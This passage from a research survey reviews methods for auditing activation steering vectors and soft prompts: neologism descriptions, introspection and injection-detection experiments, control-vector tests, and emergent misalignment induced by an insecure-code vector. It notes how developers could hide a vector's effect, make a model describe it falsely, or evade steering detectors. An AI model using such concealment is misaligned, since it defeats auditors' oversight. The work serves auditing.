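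| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% | 39% |

The 83% is probably too high as a measure of how well Gemma can describe the words. The questions contain the new word, so Gemma's answers show the behaviour as well as describing it. For example, its answers about the flattery word flatter the user. Gemini saw these answers next to Gemma's ordinary ones and could describe the difference without relying on Gemma's explanation. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with the word for frequent use of "like". Gemma explained it as a focus on single, isolated thoughts, but its answers were full of "like", and Gemini's instruction was to use that filler. A behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger would probably not show up in twelve answers.

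A description can also score well and still mislead a reader. The training data for "~wrong" came from a model instructed to give factually wrong or otherwise incorrect answers. The description is a request for random words, strings of characters and misspellings, with no mention of false statements. It scored 127% because gibberish is also a wrong answer. An auditor who relied on this description would look for obvious nonsense and might miss a plausible falsehood.

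### Synonyms that work only on models

The word "lack", mentioned earlier as a synonym for one-sentence answers, came from an informal early experiment in which Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the new word. Gemma claimed that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and its list included "no", "lack" and "absence". The etymology is made up, but asking for "a lack answer" shortened Gemma's answers. Its "lack" recipe for tiramisu ended "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The same request also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4. The form of the request doesn't explain this, since asking for "a record answer" barely changed the length.

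Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*, because they cause the trained behaviour in models but seem unrelated to it to people.

Some of the synonyms seem to come from the word that training started with. The embedding for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". Of these, "single" did best in plug-in evaluation, at 5%. The embedding for short answers began as "accurate", and asking for "an accurate answer" closed 27% of the gap, not far below the 36% for the first synonym, "exact". Nearest-token projection had a similar problem in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, where it mostly showed where training began.

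The starting word doesn't always dominate, though. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained two words for Mistral 7B, both starting from "general". The first meant short answers, and the second meant answers suited to schoolchildren. The model's synonyms for the first included "brief" and "succinct", and those for the second included "childlike" and "simple". The model also described the second with made-up terms such as "Poornessily". The two words closed 95.5% and 69.2% of the gap, respectively. The written instructions that Park and colleagues had used to generate the training answers closed 94.8% and 85.7%, so a developer who wanted these behaviours could have used a readable prompt and lost almost nothing.

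### Recognising a behaviour without describing it

More training on a new word doesn't necessarily help a model explain it. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained words for harmful traits, such as giving reckless advice about extreme sports, in three models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. They used each word as a label while fine-tuning a model on harmful examples, then deleted the word so that users couldn't type it to bring the behaviour back.

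They trained each word on several kinds of question, such as whether a given answer contains the trait and which of two answers contains more of it. In a pilot on smaller models, words trained only on requests of the form "Give me a ~ answer" failed the tests of recognition and comparison in 11 of 12 settings. So Hewitt and colleagues' training may not teach a model to recognise the behaviour a word stands for.

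With the full set of questions, all three large models learned to recognise reckless sports advice at least 93% of the time. Africa and Holmes then asked each model what the word meant and collected 90 one-word answers. Qwen's most frequent answer was "imbalance", though it sometimes gave "risky", "careless" or "negligence". Gemma mostly answered "understand" and "lied", and none of its frequent answers related to danger. OLMo answered "entity" and "object", which fit the starting word, "thing".

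The word still worked as a label in all three models. But before fine-tuning, using it as a system prompt barely changed how likely Qwen was to give reckless answers, and had no effect on Gemma. A word that changes behaviour more strongly might be easier to describe.

### A soft prompt inside a sentence

In the April 2026 blog post *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable*, Maher tested whether a soft prompt is easier to describe when it sits inside a sentence. Maher trained two soft prompts for Gemma 3 4B, each made of four vectors, to reproduce the effect of the instruction "Be concise." Training reduced the KL divergence between the model's predictions with the soft prompt and its predictions with the instruction. Maher put one soft prompt before the user's message, as usual. The other filled the gap in "Be ___", and Maher varied this sentence during training ("Act ___", "You should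 ___") so that the vectors wouldn't depend on one wording.

The two soft prompts had almost the same effect, but Gemma described them very differently. For the ordinary one, placed in front of the message, its candidate descriptions included "Rewrite" and "Continue the text", and the best one mixed up conciseness with a request to summarize. For the framed one, placed inside the sentence, the candidates included "Be concise" and "Please be brief and concise". Maher then repeated the comparison with an instruction to answer in Spanish. Gemma's descriptions of the ordinary soft prompt were in Spanish, while for the framed one it wrote "Speak in Spanish".

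Maher also used a sparse autoencoder to compare the features that each soft prompt activated with those that the original target activated:

| Target | Measure | In front of the message | Inside a sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Be concise." | Share of the KL divergence closed | 97% | 99% |
| "Be concise." | Features shared, out of 532 | 5 | 36 |
| Answer in Spanish | Features shared, out of 210 | 10 | 27 |
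| Steering vector | Share of the KL divergence closed | 76% | 66% |
| Steering vector | Features shared, out of 3,579 | 21 | 73 |

The framed prompts shared more features with their targets, including features for brevity and Spanish. This fits Maher's explanation that the sentence places the vectors where a concept would normally appear. But even the framed prompt for "Be concise" shared only 7% of the instruction's features, so its accurate description doesn't show that the soft prompt works the same way as the instruction inside the model.

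The third target, a steering vector that turns the helpful assistant into a brooding literary narrator, was harder because it had no written equivalent. Maher trained soft prompts to imitate it. Gemma's descriptions of the framed soft prompt included "Emulate J.G. Ballard" and "Become a conduit for the voice of Iaeb Jagthos". Ballard was a novelist, but Jagthos seems to be invented. Both descriptions are commands to take on a character, which fits the sentence around the soft prompt.

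Maher concludes that the framed prompt makes the vector's persona easier to read. The frame may also have pushed training towards a concept that already has a name. The framed prompt activated a feature for literary self-reference that the steering vector didn't, and it activated none of the vector's strongest features, which concern tone. It also reproduced less of the effect than the ordinary soft prompt did. An auditor could train a framed prompt to imitate a company's steering vector, but the description would be of an imperfect copy. With a third of the KL divergence remaining, the auditor couldn't tell what the copy was missing.

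The study covers one model and three targets, and Maher calls the evidence preliminary. The post gives examples of descriptions but doesn't count how often they were right. The first two targets are short commands that fit easily into the sentences used. A conditional rule, such as filing any email that mentions a lawyer as spam, would be a harder test. Maher suggests that sentences like the ones used here also explain why models can describe neologisms, but Africa and Holmes's results show that a sentence alone isn't always enough.

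### What readability costs

Training an intervention to be readable might make it less effective, and Patel and colleagues conclude that this trade-off is fundamental. In their search for prompts made of real tokens, described earlier, they encouraged natural-looking text by rewarding low *perplexity*, a measure of how hard the text is for another language model to predict. This reward lowered accuracy by ten percentage points for five-token prompts and by nine for fifteen-token prompts. Accuracy fell to chance when they rewarded only predictability, but that is weak evidence of a trade-off because nothing in that search rewarded doing the task.

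The prompts lost accuracy and still weren't readable. One of the fifteen-token prompts began "Site Site Site Manager Manager", which is predictable mainly because it repeats words. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that perplexity may be a poor measure of what people can understand. Their experiment, on small models from the GPT-2 era, shows that a search optimising for a flawed substitute for readability can produce unreadable prompts.

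Other results suggest that making an intervention readable can reduce its performance only slightly. Maher's framed prompt for "Be concise" lost no performance, and Khashabi and colleagues' soft prompts whose nearest tokens correctly described the task were almost as accurate as unrestricted ones. With the steering vector as the target, framing lowered performance by ten percentage points in Maher's work. The size of the loss may depend on whether the behaviour has a short name, but one difficult target isn't enough to establish that.

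Some developers also have a reason to avoid readability. Africa and Holmes want a label that no user can reach by typing. When they started the label from the word "dangerous" instead of "thing", ordinary English brought the harmful behaviour back more easily.

### Making a vector from text

A developer can also start with a text and compute the vector from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with their natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into text and back. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the autoencoder's text suggested that the model was planning to rhyme it with "rabbit". They edited the text, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor AR then turned both versions into activations, and the difference gave a steering vector:

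$$\Delta = \text{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \text{AR}(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta\rVert}$$

They added this vector at a single token, the line break between the two lines. When the vector was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

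The vector might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, since the edited text contained it. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt said that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the autoencoder's text and built a vector from the edit. With this vector, the model gave odd numbers more often than with a random one, even though the edit didn't name any number.

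These results support only the part of the text that the researchers edited, because anything in both versions largely cancels out when one reconstruction is subtracted from the other. The original text about the couplet also contained false claims, such as a heading that read "Foolish poetry!", but the edit still worked.

Other researchers have trained networks that turn written instructions directly into steering vectors. In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained one on about 16,000 instructions. They tested it on AxBench, a steering benchmark that gives up to 2 points for following the instruction, answering the user and writing fluently. Their best version scored 0.93 on unseen instructions with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, compared with 1.09 for putting the instruction in the prompt. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) introduced a newer method, FLAS, which scored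 1.11 on unseen instructions with the same model.

These methods give an auditor a readable instruction but no fixed vector to check it against. The best version of HyperSteer also takes the user's message as input, so it produces a different vector for each message. A version given only the instruction scored 0.63. FLAS moves the activations in several steps along curved paths that vary between token positions. The instruction records what the developer asked for, as a system prompt does, but an auditor would still have to test what the network did with it.

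### Whether the descriptions are true

Hewitt et al. and Maher trained their vectors only to change the model's behaviour and asked for descriptions afterwards, so training rewarded neither descriptions that people would like nor true ones. Some descriptions were accurate, such as "Be concise" and "succinct", while others were fluent inventions, such as the Greek etymology and the voice of Iaeb Jagthos. An auditor who didn't know what the vector was for would have trouble telling the accurate descriptions from the invented ones.

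Plug-in evaluation only partly solves this, because words like "lack" can do well on it. An accurate description can also score worse than a bare name. In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) gave several open models examples of a logical operation called XOR. Adding the name "XOR", which would mean nothing to a reader who didn't already know it, improved the models' accuracy much more than adding a correct explanation of the operation.

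A familiar word can also make people too confident that they understand a vector. Hewitt and colleagues' position paper gives the example of a "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI found in a language model. The name suggests that the neuron tracks what people mean by sentiment, but what it tracks probably differs from that in systematic ways. They recommend a new label to remind readers that the match is unproven. By the same reasoning, "Be concise" is a riskier description than "~short", because an auditor has less reason to check for differences.

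These experiments also assume an honest developer. A dishonest one could train a vector to cause a behaviour and also make the model give a harmless description when asked. None of these studies tried this, but Khashabi and colleagues did something similar with nearest-token readings and lost little accuracy. An auditor could guard against it by training a new word or framed prompt to imitate the behaviour the vector causes, then asking the model to describe the imitation. The imitation wouldn't learn the false description unless the developer's vector produced it in the auditor's training conversations.

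## Asking the steered model what was done to it

An auditor could also question the steered model instead of using interpretability tools. Its answers might reveal that something was added to its activations, what the addition represents, or how it changes the model's behaviour. Some models can sometimes report that something was added. The evidence that they can identify what was added is weaker, and researchers have barely tested whether a model can describe how a vector changes its behaviour. Unlike a trained word or a framed soft prompt, a steering vector does not appear in the question about it, so the model can detect it only through its effect on later activations.

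### The injection experiment

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025, set out the experiment that most later studies follow. To make a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations on the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its network, and asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. In some trials, Lindsey added a vector to the model's activations from just before the question until the end of the answer, and in others added nothing.

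A trial counted as a success if the model answered coherently, said yes before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The order mattered because a steered model tends to start talking about the concept and could then notice something odd by reading its own words. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

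Lindsey checked whether the vectors simply made Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to anything by asking it unrelated questions that it normally answers with no. The injections did not produce more yeses. Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model, failed a similar check. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* that injection raised its score for "yes" just as much on questions like whether the Moon is made of green cheese.

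Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that a model is steered or not, and that the model notices steering 20% of the time without ever raising a false alarm. A yes would settle the question. After a no, the probability of steering would still be

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 44\%$$

Asking again may not help much, since the model failed to detect some concepts even at injection strengths where it detected others. The 20% detection rate also depends on a prompt that explains the experiment. When Lindsey injected concepts and asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept.

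### Noticing and naming

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on open models, whose internals anyone can examine. Gemma 3 27B detected 39% of injections at the paper's most-used setting, again without false alarms. The version of Gemma without assistant training reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one.

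The researchers traced how the model comes to answer yes. Some features in Gemma's later layers, which they call gates, push the model towards answering no when nothing has disturbed it. An injected vector activates many features in earlier layers, each sensitive to a different kind of disturbance, and together these suppress the gates. When the researchers restored the gates to their normal activity during steering, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

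Naming the concept depended much less on the gates. To test naming separately, the researchers started the model's answer with a sentence that already claimed detection and let the model fill in the concept. It named the right one 57.7% of the time, and 46.2% of the time with the gates restored. Naming may not require any self-knowledge, because adding a "bread" vector in a late layer makes "bread" a likely next word.

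Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* that models detect a disturbance without identifying what it is. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected up to 53.9% of injections but never named more than 13.9% correctly. Of its 4,733 wrong answers, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong answer. Most of the others were also common, concrete and pleasant things, regardless of the injected concept.

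Noticing an injection and naming the injected concept seem to be separate processes. When the researchers stopped steering at the end of the question, Qwen noticed injections about as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less often, at least for injections in the middle and later layers. Right names also tended to appear later in an answer than wrong ones. This fits the idea that the model first guesses and that continued steering sometimes pulls it to the right word.

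In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that some information about the concept remains after the steering stops. They steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first part of a conversation. Then they removed the vector and asked the model to pick the concept from a shuffled list of nine. With the best of 24 prompts, the choice read from a layer near the end of the model was correct 99.9% of the time for "programming" and 89% for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that this shows only that the effects of steering persist, not that the model recognises them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept the point. The test was also easier than an audit, because the researchers supplied the list and read the choice from inside the model.

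### How the question changes the answer

Whether a model reports an injection depends heavily on how it is asked. With Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' plainest prompt, Qwen gave "yes" a probability of 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. When they added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a text explaining how a transformer could use its earlier internal states, the probabilities rose to 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same text lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9% (guessing gives 50%). An auditor therefore can't assume that a prompt that works on one model will work on another.

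The final answer may also fail to show a signal that is present earlier in the model. After an injection, the layers shortly before the end of Qwen favoured "yes" much more strongly than its output did. Assistant training may contribute to this, since it often teaches models to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction that Gemma uses to refuse requests, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

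Macar and colleagues also trained a vector that stays present all the time to improve Gemma's reports about other vectors. On concepts not used in training, detection rose by about 75 percentage points without any false alarms. So one vector can greatly change what a model reports about another. They wanted more accurate reports, but a developer with something to hide could presumably train a vector that keeps the gates active and the model answering no.

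### Training models to notice

Developers can also train a model's weights so that it notices steering. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on vectors for 500 concepts, using *adapters*, which are small sets of extra weights. They then tested the models on 121 new concepts. For five of the models, they also checked whether noticing a vector helped the model resist it. They asked the model factual questions while steering it towards a particular wrong answer, and counted how often it gave that answer.

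| Model | Noticed steering, before training | Noticed steering, after | Named the concept, after | Gave the wrong answer, before | Gave the wrong answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% | 21.2% | 34.8% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% | | |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% | 14.1% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% | | |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% | 24.2% | 28.6% |
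| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% | 33.0% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% | 33.0% | 42.6% |

None of the trained models raised a false alarm in the main test, but all five became easier to steer. Part of the increase arose because the original models often produced garbled text under strong steering, which doesn't count as the intended wrong answer, while the trained ones stayed fluent. Training also raised Qwen 2.5 32B's compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23% without any steering, and lowered Gemma's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 82.8% to 13.0%. The results therefore show that a model can notice a vector and still follow it, but not that noticing a vector makes a model more susceptible to it.

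The detectors also miss some kinds of steering vectors. Rivera and Africa trained them on vectors computed as differences between average activations. Gemma detected vectors from other methods if they pointed in a similar direction, including 91% of those from a logistic regression classifier. It detected only 1% of vectors made with principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activations vary most, even though they had been scaled to the same length. This exception matters because Pearson-Vogel and colleagues steered their model with vectors made using a form of that method. Someone who knew how a detector had been trained could choose a method whose vectors it would miss.

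### Detecting a vector or detecting something odd

In the usual injection experiment, the model's state is unusual only when someone has injected a vector, so a model that correctly reports an injection may have recognised tampering with its activations or may just have noticed something odd. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, separated these two possibilities by adding trials with no injection, in which a strange prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

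Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B passed the ordinary test, but they often classified the strange prompts as injections too. Singh and colleagues then gave the models three possible answers: "an injection", "a manipulation of the text", or "nothing". Llama performed near chance and mostly chose "an injection", while Qwen mostly chose "nothing". They conclude that the ordinary test can't establish introspection, which they take to require that a model represent facts about its own internal states, but they don't conclude that models lack it.

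Some of the other studies support their reading. In one condition, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues falsely told Qwen that they had fine-tuned its weights, and it detected the injections about as well as when they described the method correctly. Lederman and Mahowald found that a steered Qwen3-235B also made absurd claims. At one setting, it reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16.3%. It reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, but steering had plainly made it more likely to accept strange suggestions.

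Other controls suggest that not every oddity leads a model to report an injection. Lederman and Mahowald made it look as though the model had replied "Bread" to the explanation of the experiment instead of the normal "Ok". Neither model reported an injection when there was none. Lindsey found that random vectors had to be much longer than concept vectors for Opus 4.1 to detect any of them, and even then it detected only 9 in 100.

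Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, designed a test in which a tendency to say yes doesn't improve the score. The model sees ten labeled words and has to say at which one the researchers injected a vector, or answer "none". Three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters found the right word in 44% to 66% of injected trials on average, compared with 10% for guessing. With random vectors of the same length, they did worse than chance. Putting the concept's name into the list without an injection rarely led them to pick it. The averages are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept the 300 concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials. These controls also don't overturn Singh and colleagues' result, because an out-of-place word in a list is much less odd than an instruction to be obsessed.

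The objection matters less when the auditor writes the prompt. If the text is ordinary and the model still reports something odd, the text probably didn't cause the report. In a customer's conversation, though, a strange message could produce the same report as a hidden vector.

Injections may also be easy to find. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026), a simple classifier predicted from a model's activations which of nine sentences the researchers had disturbed. It was right 37.2% of the time when the model's weights were random and untrained, compared with 11% for guessing. Early in the model's training, the classifier reached 98.3%, while the model's own answers were still at chance. The fully trained model answered correctly 89.6% of the time for injections at the first layer, but only 37.7% for injections six layers further up.

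That sensitivity may help explain a large negative result. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) asked eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters whether someone had altered their computation, and none did better than chance over more than 78,000 measurements. The models' size can't be the whole reason, since Zou and colleagues got positive results from models of similar size. But they had chosen the layer, strength and concepts that worked best, which an auditor can't do for a vector that a company has already made. In two of Ferrara's models, a simple classifier detected the alteration from the same activations with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. An auditor who can read the activations would do better to train such a classifier than to ask the model.

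### What the vector makes the model do

The vectors in most of these experiments represented things like bread and volcanoes. A company's vector is more likely to change how a model treats its users, and the question "Do you detect an injected thought?" doesn't cover that kind of change. Even if the model correctly answered "honesty", the auditor still wouldn't know whether the vector increases or reduces honesty, or in which conversations.

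*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a vector that injects a "pain" state and clearly changes a model's behaviour. A classifier could still detect the state at the point where the model forms its answer, and the researchers could train the model to name it without error. Without that training, none of the ways they asked about the state produced more reports of it than the matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points.

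The closest evidence on whether models can describe a learned behaviour comes from adapters instead of vectors. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3 models to choose products for invented characters, each with hidden preferences about features such as price and noise. They then asked the models how much weight each character gave to each feature, a question the training had not covered. Partway through training, the 32-billion-parameter model's choices matched the intended preferences with a correlation of 0.82, but its descriptions matched its own choices at only 0.25. With three times as much training, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models learned to choose well, but their descriptions never became accurate, and those of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models ended up negatively correlated with their choices. An auditor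 who questioned the large model at the earlier stage would have received a poor account of how it made its choices.

Developers could train models to give such reports, but a report can be accurate for the wrong reason. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) tested this with simple signals, such as the activation of a single neuron. Models trained in the ordinary way learned to rely on other information that usually accompanied the signal, so their reports could fail when that information no longer matched the signal. Training on cases where the researchers had altered the signal themselves reduced the problem.

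Steering adds a difficulty that these studies of trained models don't have, because the vector acts on the same layers that produce the report. Lindsey's "ocean" vector once shaped the answer in which Opus 4.1 denied detecting it: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's side of a conversation where it made no sense. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. After Lindsey added a "bread" vector to the activations from before that word, the model accepted it as intentional. Similarly, a model steered to flatter its users might describe the flattery as its honest opinion, and one steered towards secrecy might say that nothing had changed.

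Removing the steering vector before asking, as Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did, stops the vector from acting on the answer directly. But the model still reads keys and values that it computed under steering, so the steering can still affect the answer indirectly.

Atkinson and colleagues propose a way to check a model's description of its own choices without having to trust it. They measure how much each part of an adapter contributes to the model's choices and to its description of them, then compare the two patterns. In 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, the average similarity was 0.34 for those with accurate descriptions and 0.08 for those without. A steering vector has no separate parts to score, but an auditor could try the same comparison on the layers that respond to it.

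## Measuring what an intervention does

An auditor can also compare the model's answers with and without the intervention, which does not require reading the vector or asking the model about it. The auditor only needs to switch the intervention on and off, so this works for soft prompts and learned prefixes as well as steering vectors. Interpreting the difference is harder. A company may show that its "anti-sycophancy" vector makes a model disagree with users more often, but many other vectors might do the same, and this one may also change things that nobody measured.

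### Whether the effect belongs to the named concept

The usual check is to compare a steering vector with random vectors of the same length. If the steering vector changes the behaviour more, researchers often conclude that the effect comes from the concept it was built for. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) examined how much this comparison can show. The paper used a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, computed from contrasting pairs with Panickssery and colleagues' method. It measured how far the vector shifted the model's preference away from the sycophantic answer on 128 questions.

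They began by changing what counts as "the same size". Two vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, because its later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. Luo and colleagues therefore scaled every vector until it caused about the same KL divergence from the model's normal predictions on neutral prompts. For a small intervention of strength $c$ along a direction $v$ of length 1, this divergence is

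$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\, v^\top F v$$

where the matrix $F$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to changes in each direction. Matching lengths fixes $c$ but lets $v^\top F v$ vary, so one vector could beat another just by disturbing the model more. Matching $\kappa$ prevents this, at least on the neutral prompts. They set $\kappa$ between 0.09 and 0.11 without looking at the sycophancy questions.

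They then made 320 comparison vectors of each of three kinds, 960 in total:

- *Random directions* can point anywhere in activation space.
- *Subspace directions* are random too, but lie within the eight dimensions along which the model's activations vary most.
- *Sign-randomized directions* reuse the original data. Before averaging the differences $d_i$ between paired activations, Luo and colleagues reversed each one with a probability of one half, which should remove whatever the pairs have in common.

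Random directions are easy to beat because they have almost nothing to do with the vector being tested. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, and the cosine similarities between the random vectors and the real one had a standard deviation of only 0.014.

Sign-randomized directions have the opposite problem. If all the differences pointed exactly the same way, reversing some of them would still give an average on the same line. After rescaling, it would be either the original vector or its exact opposite. Real differences agree only in part, and Luo and colleagues derive an approximate formula for how much of the original direction remains. With $u$ for the direction of the real vector, the standard deviation of the cosine similarity is about

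$$A = \frac{\text{rms}_i(d_i^\top u)}{\text{rms}_i(\lVert d_i\rVert)}$$

where rms is the root mean square over the pairs. The number of pairs cancels out, so collecting more data doesn't help. Here $A$ was 0.61 and the measured standard deviation was 0.58. A quarter of the sign-randomized vectors (25.3%) had a cosine similarity above 0.5 to the vector they were supposed to be a control for.

The real vector shifted the model's preference by 4.23 on average, measured in log-odds:

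| Comparison vectors | Effect exceeded by only 5% of them | Number that beat the real vector | Cosine similarity above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0% |
| Subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomized | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 25.3% |

The real vector's average effect passed Luo and colleagues' preset standard against the first two kinds and narrowly failed it against the third. But the four vectors that beat it were nearly copies of it, with cosine similarities of 0.80 to 0.93, so the failure is weak evidence about whether the effect comes from the concept.

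The standard also required the vector to do well on the questions where it worked worst. It failed this part against all three kinds, and on the seventh-worst question it pushed the model towards sycophancy. The vector therefore failed overall, although nobody knows how often a good vector would pass this part. Vectors that made two models continue English text in French passed the full test.

The 960 comparisons also show that many different vectors could be labeled anti-sycophancy vectors, even if they point mostly in other directions. Random directions produced 26.5% of the real vector's effect on average, and vectors with a cosine similarity to it of about 0.3 produced 73%. Direction still matters, since reversing the real vector reversed the effect. How much it matters may also depend on the model. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a vector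 for a task had a normalized effect of 0.82 in a Llama model, while four other directions of the same length stayed below 0.09. In a Qwen model, the vector's effect was 0.54, and three of the comparison directions had larger effects.

An auditor checking for sycophancy may learn more from a simpler test than from any comparison vector. A model that has become less sycophantic should correct users who are wrong and still agree with users who are right. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one from a user who was wrong and one from a user who was right. They tested one vector for Qwen and one for a DeepSeek model, scoring each in two ways. All four scores for correcting mistaken users rose. But in every case except Qwen under one scoring method, the model also did worse when the user was right, which suggests that the vector just made it more contrary. When three people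 rated the models' written answers, however, DeepSeek passed and Qwen failed. DeepSeek gave mistaken users the correct fact 17 percentage points more often than before and did no worse with users who were right, while Qwen barely changed. Because the tests disagreed, a company could have chosen the one that favored its vector.

### Misalignment from a vector about code

The most worrying evidence of side effects comes from work on *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Earlier researchers found this after fine-tuning models to write insecure code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* tests whether a steering vector can cause it too.

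The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. They then ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same requests, without the answers, and averaged the differences between the two models' activations at each layer. They added the resulting vectors to four middle layers of the original model while it read a prompt and wrote the first few tokens of its answer. They repeated this with five other models and gave each one two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT (313 requests) and HEx-PHI (300). The table shows how often the answers were both harmful and coherent.

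| Model | StrongREJECT: original | Fine-tuned | Steered | HEx-PHI: original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% | 19.8% | 23.3% | 0% | 28.7% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% | 0% | 26.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% | 11.5% | 18.2% | 0.3% | 21.7% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% | 4.3% | 32.7% | 62.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% | 2.7% | 6.7% | 15.3% |
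| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% | 4.3% | 8.0% | 34.0% |

Steering did more damage than the fine-tuning it came from in every case. The source of the problem would also have been harder to guess from the answers, because the fine-tuned models often put unnecessary code into their harmful answers and the steered ones did so less.

As a control, the researchers built a vector in the same way from secure code. With this vector, the model gave no harmful answers to the 613 requests, and nearly all its answers were coherent. So this way of making vectors doesn't always cause harm. But the researchers didn't match the two vectors by length or by KL divergence, so the secure-code vector may have disturbed the model less.

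Calling this effect "emergent misalignment" also slightly overstates what these tests measured. In the earlier fine-tuning work, models gave disturbing answers to innocent, open-ended questions while still refusing many harmful requests. Here every test prompt was a harmful request, so the results show that a vector derived from code weakens refusals across many subjects, but not whether the steered models would also offer harmful ideas in response to innocent questions.

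### Side effects of ordinary vectors

Vectors made for useful purposes can have side effects too, not just those made from deliberately bad data, like the insecure-code vector. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open models towards each of about 50 behaviours, such as thoroughness or taking initiative, and had another model score the answers on 67 behaviours. On average, each vector significantly changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. The typical change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random directions.

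Much of this followed a single pattern, in which a vector made the model more elaborate or more terse and changed many scores together. Less intuitively, steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18% to 26% had effects that went in opposite directions like this.

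Developers therefore can't rely on the common check of whether a new vector has low cosine similarity to the vector for a behaviour they want to protect, such as refusal. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't predict opposite effects. In these models it explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and a vector's similarity to the refusal direction was not positively correlated with its effect on refusals.

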